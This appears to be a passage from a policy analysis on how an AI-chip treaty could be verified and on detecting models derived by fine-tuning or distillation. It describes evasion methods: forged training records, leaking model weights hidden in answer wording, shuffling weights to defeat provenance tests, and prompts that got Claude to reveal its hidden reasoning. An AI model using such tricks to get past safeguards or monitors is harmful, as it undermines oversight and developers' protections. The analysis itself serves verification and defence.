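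A Hopper match is even less informative, because the H100 SXM, H200 and H800 leave the same pattern although US rules have treated them differently. In 2026, for instance, the US loosened its restrictions on the H200. If DeepSeek had not disclosed that it used H800s for V3, nobody could have told from the weights whether it used those or smuggled H100s.

DePue published the code and samples of the weights so that others could repeat some of the tests. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* called the evidence strong, but a news report does not replicate the tests. Antipov wrote that, as of 16 November, there was no independent confirmation of all the findings.

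### Rounding differences in a model's output

A second kind of trace appears when a chip runs a finished model. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of the steps can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds up to 101.

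Different chips and programs add numbers in different orders, which can lead to small rounding differences. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model, prompt and software give different outputs on different chips, even when the model always picks the most likely next token. Most rounding differences are too small to affect the text. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

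These differences are useful to an inspector only if they are repeatable. In experiments with dozens of combinations of hardware and software, they mostly were. With all settings fixed, the results were nearly always identical to the last bit, and changing the settings often shifted them consistently. An inspector with the same type of chip could detect any change that affected the arithmetic, including a different method of compressing the weights. With another type of chip, the inspector could still detect a different compression method or a different algorithm for comparing tokens, but could not distinguish subtler changes, such as a different order of addition, from the differences between the chips. Some settings, including the number of prompts the chip processed at once, had no detectable effect.

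Keeping every setting fixed is hard. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how outputs vary even when the software is supposed to produce the same output every time. Ronan (2026), in *Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From*, tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models on Blackwell chips and traced such variation to the order of requests, saved files of compiled code, the individual device and the state of the server. An inspector who did not know about these causes might mistake ordinary variation for a false declaration.

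The larger problem for a rule on training is that rounding differences in an answer come from the chip that produced the answer. If a developer trains a model on smuggled H100s and a customer runs it on an AMD chip, the output will carry traces of the AMD chip. If a treaty covered answers computed on controlled chips, the technique could help with the borderline case of a foreign company that keeps its weights at home and sells only the answers. But an inspector would need those weights to repeat the calculation, and the company doesn't share them. Rounding differences are more promising for checking a developer's records, because an inspector can repeat recorded work and compare the results.

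### How much the evidence would prove

If a treaty defines a restricted model by the chips, the compute, the licence and the training date, an authority that finds a Blackwell match would have evidence on only some of these points. The table assumes a compute threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| What the authority must show | What the weights contribute | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained on controlled chips | Strong evidence about the chips that created the starting values | Evidence that the same chips did the training |
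| Training took more than 10²⁴ FLOP | The number of parameters | The number of training tokens, and the share of the work done on controlled chips |
| The developer had no licence | Nothing | Sales, rental and licence records |
| Training took place after the treaty began | Only that the model is no older than the chip | A release date or training logs |

A clear match is easily good enough as a lead. If the authority can inspect only a few developers a year, a Blackwell match in a model from a country that should have no Blackwell chips is an excellent reason to inspect that model's developer. A mistake at this stage would mean some lost time and extra paperwork for an innocent developer.

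A presumption would go further, because the authority would treat the model as restricted unless its developer showed otherwise. This seems justified for a non-party's model if a second laboratory has repeated the analysis and reproduced the starting values on physical chips. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 would already meet the second condition. The developer is also best placed to rebut the presumption, since it has the training logs and rental contracts. It could show that it had moved the run to uncontrolled chips or bought the controlled ones before the treaty took effect. Under a treaty that ended chip sales to non-parties, few developers there could hold a licence, so the missing evidence about licences would matter less than it does under US law. Inside the treaty countries, a match would be a poor basis for a presumption because many companies would train lawfully on the same chips.

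The match alone does not support a finding of breach. It does not show whether there was a licence, and the 24 successful checks can't exclude an error rate of several per cent. That rate is tolerable for choosing whom to inspect but too high for barring a company from a market without hearing its side.

Finding no match should count for very little in a developer's favour, because a developer who knows of such traces may avoid leaving them. Deccan Herald reported earlier in 2026 that a US official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips. The method will probably work best on models released before November 2026, but a new treaty would exempt most of these because of their age.

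The method also needs the weights, so outsiders can test open-weight models but not closed ones. If only open models were tested, developers would have another reason to keep their weights secret. A treaty could require the developer of a closed model to give inspectors a sample of rows from the weights, which might be enough, since the check on Kimi K3 needed only 13 rows. But inspectors would have to choose the rows and confirm that they came from the model on sale, because a developer could otherwise supply rows from an older model trained on permitted chips.

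## Proving hardware and compute with records, inspections and chip attestation

The developer and the data centre have much better evidence than the weights provide of how much of the training a chip did and whether its owner had a licence. But they have to collect most of it during the training run.

A developer in a treaty country has a reason to cooperate with inspectors, because it wants a certificate that its model is unrestricted. Inspectors can ask it to register its training run in advance, keep certain records and let them into the building. A developer in a non-party country can refuse these requests, and its government may forbid it to cooperate.

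### Counting chips and reading invoices

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras that would show any chips leaving or arriving. Scher and Thiergart write that governments could begin this immediately. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, the top level on a four-level scale that runs down to speculative. The main drawback of inspection is the labour it takes.

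If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider already records the chip type and chip-hours for billing. Ansari rates these records as deployable now too. They are independent of the developer, though a provider in a non-party country might alter them for a good customer. Each provider's records also leave out any chips the developer owns or rents elsewhere.

Inspections work best if they begin before training. If an inspector arrives a month after training, the developer may already have swapped the chips in the racks. Counting chips and checking invoices also don't show what the chips computed.

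### Repeating parts of the training

A training transcript is a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat any part of a training run. The procedure below follows *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking researchers' training runs, and adds some safeguards that Baker and colleagues discuss.

1. Before the run, the developer declares its code, settings and training data. A random draw that it does not control fixes the model's starting values and the order of the data.
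2. During the run, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and of the training program's internal state. It computes a hash of each checkpoint (a short code that changes if anybody alters the file) and deposits the hashes with the inspectors.
3. The inspectors choose some of the segments between checkpoints at random. They use a random number that did not exist when the developer deposited the hashes, so the developer could not have known which segments to get right.
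4. For each chosen segment, they load the first checkpoint, repeat the training steps on the declared data and measure how far their result is from the developer's next checkpoint. *SciCheck* compares this gap with the distance the weights moved during the segment.
5. They confirm that the last checkpoint is the model on sale.

Step 4 allows for a small gap because chips round numbers differently. Step 5 matters because, without it, an accurate transcript could describe a different model.

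At roughly 12 bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3 would take up about 8 terabytes, and a training run might produce thousands of them. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by drawing segments after each full pass through the training data, so that the developer can delete the rest. Developers of large language models often go through most of their data only once, so inspectors would have to draw segments more than once per pass.

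The inspectors don't need to repeat much of the run to catch widespread cheating:

chance of catching a false record = 1 − (1 − share of false segments)^(segments checked)

If 5 per cent of a training run's segments are false, checking 60 segments at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. In a run of 10,000 segments, this check repeats 0.6 per cent of the work. For a run like DeepSeek-V3's, it would take about 16,000 chip-hours.

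It is hard to find somewhere to run checks that need the developer's weights and code. The developer does not want to give them to foreign inspectors, and the inspectors do not want to use the developer's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest a separate cluster where the inspectors supply and guard the chips while the developer controls what information leaves the room. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

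*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves most of the work to the developer. A program running beside the training job writes a signed chain of records, each containing a compact summary of the weights, and occasionally repeats a training step to check it. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training at most 19 per cent slower and used at most 11 per cent more memory. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price, a 19 per cent slowdown would add about $1 million to the cost of training V3. The practical version relies on the developer being unable to tamper with the program, which runs on the developer's own machines.

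Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was done correctly and reveal nothing else about it, would remove the need to repeat any of the computation. They are far too slow for large models. Liu and Sharma cite a method that takes just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, each step of DeepSeek-V3's training would take up to 19 hours. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes work on such proofs as beginning to produce prototypes. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a less computationally demanding check based on repeated calculations, describes the proofs as too demanding for routine training of large models.

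Ansari classes proof of training in general as needing research and development. Even a perfect training transcript would be better evidence of how much compute was used than of which hardware was used. If inspectors rerun a segment of the training on the declared type of chip and the results match bit for bit, that is good evidence that that type was used, but not that the chips were licensed.

### Forged training records

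Repeating segments of a training run shows that the declared steps lead to the declared results. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors must also rule out a record made without doing the declared run. For example, a developer might train a model on smuggled chips and then construct a plausible history that ends in the same weights.

In a narrower forgery, the developer replaces some of the training data in the record with other data that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors that known forgeries leave with the ordinary differences between honest repeats of the same training. The forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an inspector could easily detect them. But the experiments used small image classifiers. One had 5.75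 million parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 is more than 100,000 times larger than that.

Random checks are also poor at finding a single false segment. If a developer joins the records of two different runs, only the segment at the join is wrong. Checking 60 segments out of 10,000 would find it 0.6 per cent of the time. Inspectors therefore need tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

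The random starting values and data order in step 1 are the strongest defences, because a forger can't choose values that make the forgery work. Inspectors can also test whether each checkpoint shows the usual memorisation of its most recent training data. Baker and colleagues caution that these defences have been tested only to a limited extent and that someone may find a new attack. A developer that applies for a certificate after training can't add the random draw then, so the treaty should require registration before the run starts.

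### Reports signed by the chip

Secure hardware could provide evidence about the chip itself. An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about what it is and what it ran, and it works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot allows it to run only approved system software.
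3. The chip produces a report on its hardware and software, which could include hashes of the training code, the data and the resulting weights, and signs it with the secret key.
4. An inspector checks the signature with the published key.

Nvidia's H100 already has the basic features for attestation, because cloud customers want assurance that nobody can read their data. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, wrote that protected computing on AI chips did not yet support jobs that used several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. It therefore could not be used for large training runs. In April 2026, Ansari still considered this kind of attestation to be at the research stage.

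The main weakness of chip attestation is that the developer has the chip and may be able to extract its secret key, then use it to sign anything. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable security features in 2024. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by small physical differences, which are harder to copy than a key. Their method recognised up to 100 per cent of chips in small tests.

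Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The monitoring processors in a cluster could combine their records into a single statement, such as that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number. This is close to what a treaty with a compute threshold needs. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security.

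Governments would also have to trust the factory not to secretly weaken the devices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest taking apart one finished device in every thousand. If a factory had weakened 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. The chance would be 87 per cent for 2,048 weakened devices, the number of chips in DeepSeek-V3's cluster, but only 32 per cent for about 380, the number of H100s that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days.

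Ansari cites an estimate that developing such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that enough chips would have them four years after that. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A developer can also choose which reports to show. If it trained a model on smuggled H100s, it can hand over genuine reports from some permitted chips and not mention the H100s. Inspectors could rely on a report from a Huawei chip only as far as they trust Huawei, which controls the keys.

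### Signed bills of materials

A bill of materials for a model lists what went into it. Developers usually write such descriptions themselves. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a training platform that writes the list automatically. The platform records the datasets, any earlier model used, the settings, the software and the finished weights, computes a hash of each file and signs the result. Anyone with the platform's public key can check that nobody has altered the list or the files.

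Creating the list added only about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. But the tests ran on a single machine with a consumer graphics card, and the platform accepts only a few simple kinds of job. Developers can't run their own code on it, because that code could falsify the record. A frontier developer is unlikely to accept these restrictions. The platform's creators describe it as a proof of concept that is not ready for production.

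The signature shows that a particular job on this platform produced the weights, but not where the job's inputs came from. A developer could train a model on smuggled chips, upload it as the "earlier model", train it for a few more minutes and receive an accurate, signed list. The platform cannot yet link one list to the next to trace a model's full ancestry. To support a chip rule, the lists would need these links, as well as entries for chip type and chip-hours.

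### Monitoring the network

A cluster's chips constantly exchange data during training, so inspectors could record traffic between servers and compare it with the declared job. They could keep only samples, because a single connection carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Baker and colleagues describe working out from these samples which program the cluster ran as an unsolved problem.

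*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring only the connections between the data centre and the outside world. A device there computes hashes of all the traffic and sends them to the inspectors, while the developer stores the underlying data. The inspectors can later ask for the data behind any hash and check that a declared job explains it. The device also rewrites parts of each message and adjusts its timing so that the developer cannot hide information in either.

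This would not stop a secret training run, but it would make it hard to send the resulting model out of the data centre over the network. The remaining gap is in the answers sent to ordinary customers, where small variations in wording could carry hidden data at roughly 0.1 bits per token. A data centre with 200,000 busy chips could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. If each chip served customers at the same rate, a cluster the size of DeepSeek-V3's would be about a hundred times slower. It would need about five months to leak a file of 671 gigabytes, or one byte for each of V3's parameters.

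Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but nobody has built one yet. The method still depends on guards and cameras, because someone could carry a drive out of the building.

### A ledger of chip-hours

All these methods are better at proving that something happened than that it didn't. A developer might claim that it trained a new model entirely on uncontrolled chips and support this with an excellent transcript. If it also has controlled chips, inspectors still need to know what those chips were doing at the time.

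They can find out by accounting for every chip-hour. Suppose the developer has a data centre with 2,048 H100s, licensed only for other jobs. Over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, its ledger might look like this:

| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Installed capacity (2,048 × 2,160) | 4,424,000 |
| Switched off, according to power meters | −150,000 |
| Four licensed training runs, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total | −2,696,000 |
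| Answering customers' requests | −1,000,000 |
| Declared experiments | −400,000 |
| Unexplained | 178,000 |

The unexplained part is 4 per cent of capacity. At 340 trillion operations per second, the rate from DeepSeek-V3's training, it could hold a hidden run of:

178,000 × 3,600 × (3.4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The remainder is well below a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, so this data centre could not have done enough of the new model's training to make it restricted. But it could have done a large amount of fine-tuning, as the remainder is about twice the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. After five such quarters the total would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors should carry the balance forward instead of resetting it each quarter.

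This result is less certain than it looks, because chip-hours depend on how efficiently the chips worked as well as on the number of operations. Inspectors can verify the number of operations in the four licensed runs by repeating parts of them. But a developer could use deliberately slow code, or claim that efficient code was slow, and use the time saved for a secret run. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend assuming that declared jobs ran efficiently. The table applies this assumption to the licensed training runs and the hidden run, and leaves the other entries unchanged.

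| Assumed share of the H100's 16-bit peak | Chip-hours for the licensed runs | Unexplained chip-hours | Largest hidden run in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 2,696,000 | 178,000 | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| 40% | 2,317,000 | 557,000 | 7.9 × 10²³ |
| 50% | 1,854,000 | 1,020,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |

With the same chips and the same declared jobs, the hidden run grows eightfold and crosses the threshold. An honest developer whose software reaches only 34 per cent would fail the test at 50 per cent. Inspectors could time its code on the installed chips, which would show whether the code is slow but not whether the developer slowed it on purpose. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers improve their software, which would at least save them money.

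Physical measurements can narrow down what chips were used for. Training and answering requests draw power in different patterns, and Ansari cites a classifier that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. The users in that test were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the classifier on people trying to fool it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) looks at a finer signal, the current flowing into the chip. It uses recordings from Nvidia H200s in which researchers hid training inside workloads declared as answering customer requests.

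### Chips that are not in the ledger

A ledger covers only the data centres that inspectors know about. To show that a developer used no controlled chips, inspectors would also have to rule out hidden sites and chips rented abroad.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden data centres is the first part of verification to fail as the amount of compute that matters gets smaller. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek-V3's cluster would have needed about 2 megawatts, and 380 H100s would need about 0.4 megawatts, which many ordinary buildings could supply.

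Public records also leave a large gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which had matched only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific data centres, though it looked only for large sites. It had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. A hundred thousand chips would be enough for nearly fifty clusters like DeepSeek-V3's.

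Employees may be a better source of evidence than satellites. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as the methods closest to being ready, because they need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are. A country that punishes whistleblowers severely would be hard to check this way.

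An inspected developer in a treaty country can therefore prove that its model came from the declared run and that its declared data centres had little spare capacity for another. This does not prove that it used no unlicensed chip anywhere, and a certificate should not claim that it does. A developer in a non-party country could volunteer the same transcript, and inspectors could repeat segments of it, but they could not check its ledger or look for other sites unless its government let them in.

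### What outsiders can estimate

If the developer provides nothing, analysts can still apply the rule of thumb for training compute. For an open-weight model, the main unknown is the number of training tokens. Suppose DeepSeek had not disclosed how much text it used for V3, and analysts assumed between 5 and 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (5 to 30 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 to 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The highest estimate is six times the lowest, but the whole range lies between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, so the uncertainty doesn't affect whether the model exceeds a threshold set at either value. A closed model's compute is much harder to estimate because the number of active parameters is unknown too. If each of the two guesses could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the estimate could be nine times too high or too low.

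The power supply of a known data centre limits how much computing it can do. A 2-megawatt site can power about 2,000 H100s, which at half their peak speed could do about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. Any particular model might have used none of that, because the site may have been serving customers or simulating the weather. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training.

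Officials can learn even less about a single model from chip sales. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million frontier chips to China, enough for about 550 clusters the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Such a total helps a government judge whether its export controls are working, but to find out which of those chips trained a given model, an official would have to ask the developer.

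## Detecting models derived from a restricted model by fine-tuning or distillation

A company can sell a restricted model's abilities by fine-tuning or distilling the model on licensed hardware. An inspector who checks only the company's own chip records will find nothing wrong.

Fine-tuning, merging and pruning (cutting out parts of a model to make it smaller) start from the parent model's weights, so the new file contains altered copies of them. Distillation passes only text from the original model (the teacher) to the new one (the student). Copied weights are fairly easy to detect, but a distilled model may show no reliable sign of its teacher. Whether a derivative should stay restricted is a legal choice, but officials have to identify its parent first.

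### Comparing the weights of two models

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small calculating units, called hidden units, whose order is arbitrary. Swapping unit 17 with unit 900, along with their connections, does not change the model's answers. Unit 17 of a fine-tuned copy usually still resembles unit 17 of its parent, but there is no special resemblance between the units numbered 17 in two models that started from different random values.

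Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a test:

1. Take the same layer from both models.
2. Pair each unit in one model with a unit in the other, so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall.
3. Check whether the paired units have the same positions.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is the chance that two unrelated models would agree at least this well, and combine the results from all layers.

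With only ten units, there would be 10! = 3,628,800 possible pairings, so a perfect match would occur by chance less than once in three million tries. A layer in a real model has thousands of units, so p-values can be extremely small.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B. Their test identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, was made by training Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens, or 37.5 per cent of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. The test still clearly linked the two, although that exceeds the one-third share at which the EU may treat a modifier as a new provider. The same method confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

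A developer can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, so the researchers built a second version. In many models, two sets of weights feed each hidden unit, and a shuffle has to move both together or the model stops working properly. The second version pairs the hidden units of one model with those of the other using one set of weights, pairs them again using the other set, and checks whether the two pairings agree, which shuffling does not affect.

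The second version gave values near zero for every related pair. It also detected a fine-tuned model after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 blocks of hidden units with a block trained from scratch. It could identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to make two smaller, pruned models. The merge described earlier, with 99.9 per cent restricted weights, should also be easy to detect, because its units are almost identical to the restricted model's.

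False alarms matter more when an authority screens many models. The first version has an exact false-positive rate, so a threshold of 0.001 wrongly flags one unrelated pair in a thousand. The second version has no such guarantee, but its values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread out much as true p-values would be. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different starting values and compared them at four stages. The second version's lowest value was 0.027, a false alarm at the customary threshold of 0.05.

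Suppose an authority compares a million public models with ten restricted ones:

expected false alarms = number of comparisons × threshold

Ten million comparisons would produce about 10,000 false alarms at a threshold of 0.001, but an expected 0.1 at 10⁻⁸. The stricter threshold should miss few real copies, because many related pairs in the experiments had values below 10⁻³⁰⁰. But 141 unrelated pairs are far too few to confirm that the second version's error rate is that low, so officials should check a match before acting on it.

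A match also does not show which model came first, or whether both came from a third. If a restricted developer and another company both started from Llama, the test would link their models even if the company had never used the restricted one. Officials would have to compare both models with Llama and check the release dates.

### When only the answers are available

Many products built on open weights, such as Cursor's Composer 2, are closed, so outsiders can send them questions but cannot inspect their weights. Comparing two models' answers to the same questions is an unreliable way to tell whether one was derived from the other. When Zhu and colleagues compared next-token predictions, Code Llama differed more from its parent, Llama 2, than two independently trained models differed from each other.

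*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) found a better signal in the order of the training data. A model memorizes text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on, and fine-tuned copies inherit this pattern. An investigator who has the parent's training texts, in order, can measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. If later texts tend to get higher probabilities, the suspect probably descends from the parent. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model should show no such trend, which gives the test an exact false-positive rate.

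The researchers tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower. The test works best if an investigator can see the suspect model's token probabilities, but the investigator can also estimate them from the model's answers.

The method can also work on text alone, when the investigator cannot query the model. One variant looks for phrases from the training data and needs several hundred thousand tokens of text. Another needs only a few hundred tokens, but the investigator must first repeat the last part of the parent model's training several times with the data in different orders. At DeepSeek's reported costs, repeating the last 1 per cent of V3's training would cost about $53,000 each time.

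All of these variants require the parent's training data in the order it was used. Under a treaty, the parent would be a non-party's model, and its developer would have no reason to supply that data. But an authority would have jurisdiction over the company selling the derivative and any cloud company hosting it, so it would usually be simpler to demand the derivative's weights and compare them with the parent's published ones. The order test is more useful to a developer that wants to find out who is using its own model.

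| Test | What the investigator needs | Result | Effect of changes to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of hidden units | Both sets of weights | Found all 69 related pairs | Survived 750 billion tokens of further training, but shuffling defeats it |
| Agreement between two pairings | Both sets of weights | Near zero for all related pairs | Survived shuffling and the retraining of single blocks |
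| Order of training data | The parent's ordered data and the suspect's answers | About 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six of 40-odd cases | Works on fine-tuned copies, with some weak results |
| Similarity of answers | Both models' answers | Unreliable | Fine-tuning can make a copy look less related than a stranger |

### Marks that a student might inherit

Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher because its training starts from its own random weights. A test on weights therefore cannot detect distillation, and any evidence from the distilled model itself has to come from its outputs.

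One possibility is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", and the division changes with the preceding words. The model favours green tokens slightly. Readers notice nothing, but somebody with the key can count the green tokens:

sigma = (green tokens − half of all tokens) ÷ (½ × √all tokens)

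If 60 per cent of a 400-token answer is green, the result is (240 − 200) ÷ 10 = 4 sigma. A student model trained on such answers may learn a weaker version of the watermark, but an investigator can compensate by collecting more text. If 51 per cent of the student's text is green, 400 tokens give only 0.4 sigma, while 40,000 tokens give 4 sigma.

Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that models can learn to write watermarked text, but that further fine-tuning removes the learned watermark. Most developers continue training a model after distillation, so they might remove the watermark unintentionally.

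A treaty would also depend on non-party developers to add the watermark, and they have no reason to mark their models' answers for foreign inspectors. If a model's weights are public, anyone can run it with software that omits any watermark added during text generation. American developers do have a reason to watermark, since they want to catch companies copying them, but their watermarks would identify models distilled from lawful ones.

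Student models may also copy other patterns from the teacher model, such as phrases it often uses, or even identify themselves by its name. This is weak evidence of distillation, because a model can learn the same patterns from chatbot text on public websites.

### The campaigns against Claude

The best evidence of distillation so far comes from the original model's usage logs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of harvesting answers from its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used resellers that hide where requests come from.

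Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, other firms' observations. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

The numbers in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) are much larger.

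| Developer | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
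| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |

Many of the campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its final answer. Anthropic normally hides these or shows only a summary. According to the September report, Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning by adding an instruction to each request. Another developer asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved the coded reference that stands in for a hidden trace, then got Claude to turn it back into text in a new session.

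According to Just Security, OpenAI also told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes another attempt, begun in early July, to extract hidden reasoning.

The exchange counts need care because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, supports chip controls, and is the only party with the full logs. Its totals also include exchanges that may never have become training data. Moonshot, for instance, allegedly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's replies as if they came from Kimi. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

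None of the three developers named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate and widely used, but objects to the fake accounts and the lack of permission. Fortune (2026) described a debate about where the wrongdoing ends and standard industry practice begins.

It is also unclear how much the student models gained from Claude's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models, but the number of exchanges with Claude cannot show this. Measuring the gain would require training the same student with and without Claude's answers and comparing the results, which only the student's developer could do.

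The main lesson for a treaty is that the detection relied heavily on the teacher's developer. An authority looking for students of a restricted model would need logs from a company in a non-party country, and that company may be happy to see its model spread. If the weights are public, there are no such logs, because the student's developer can run the teacher on its own computers.

Even good logs won't reveal every case of distillation. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren 2026) describes resellers of access to American models who sell records of their customers' conversations to Chinese developers. Anthropic found that SenseTime, a Chinese company, had bought such transcripts. The original requests would have looked like ordinary use to the teacher model's developer.

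### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

On 22 July 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. He made a separate accusation about the chips used for Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers had gone into K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made it possible.

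The timing was tight. Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off worldwide after the US government's directive of 12 June. On 30 June, about two weeks before K3 came out, it announced that access would return. By then, the main training of K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would have been finished or nearly finished. But developers often add a teacher model's answers in the last stage of training, and Moonshot might have collected some of Fable 5's answers before the shutdown.

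Anthropic's September report only partly supports the accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 into K3. It attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot and says that Moonshot used extracted reasoning to train its models, but it describes the campaigns since February as aimed at Claude's Opus models. It says the "vast majority" of the customer requests that Moonshot passed on went to Opus. The only attempt on Fable 5 it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. The public evidence that Moonshot harvested answers from Opus is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it distilled Fable 5.

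The weight tests could not show whether K3 was distilled from Fable 5, even if Anthropic supplied Fable 5's weights, because a student's weights are independent of its teacher's. A finding of distillation would make K3 a restricted model under a chip rule only if Anthropic had trained Fable 5 on unlicensed chips, which nobody has alleged.

### Whether developers can stop it

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimated that new measures had cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent, though it described the evidence as early. For some recent models, new accounts can no longer edit the earlier parts of a conversation around Claude's reasoning, a common way of extracting that reasoning. Anthropic has since applied this restriction to all accounts that use Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 through its API.

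*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests and that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts. In Anthropic's own experiment, a student model trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. Hiding the full traces therefore made the student worse, but it still learned a good deal from the summaries.

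OpenAI also reports that, in its tests, the success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning fell from 54.0 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

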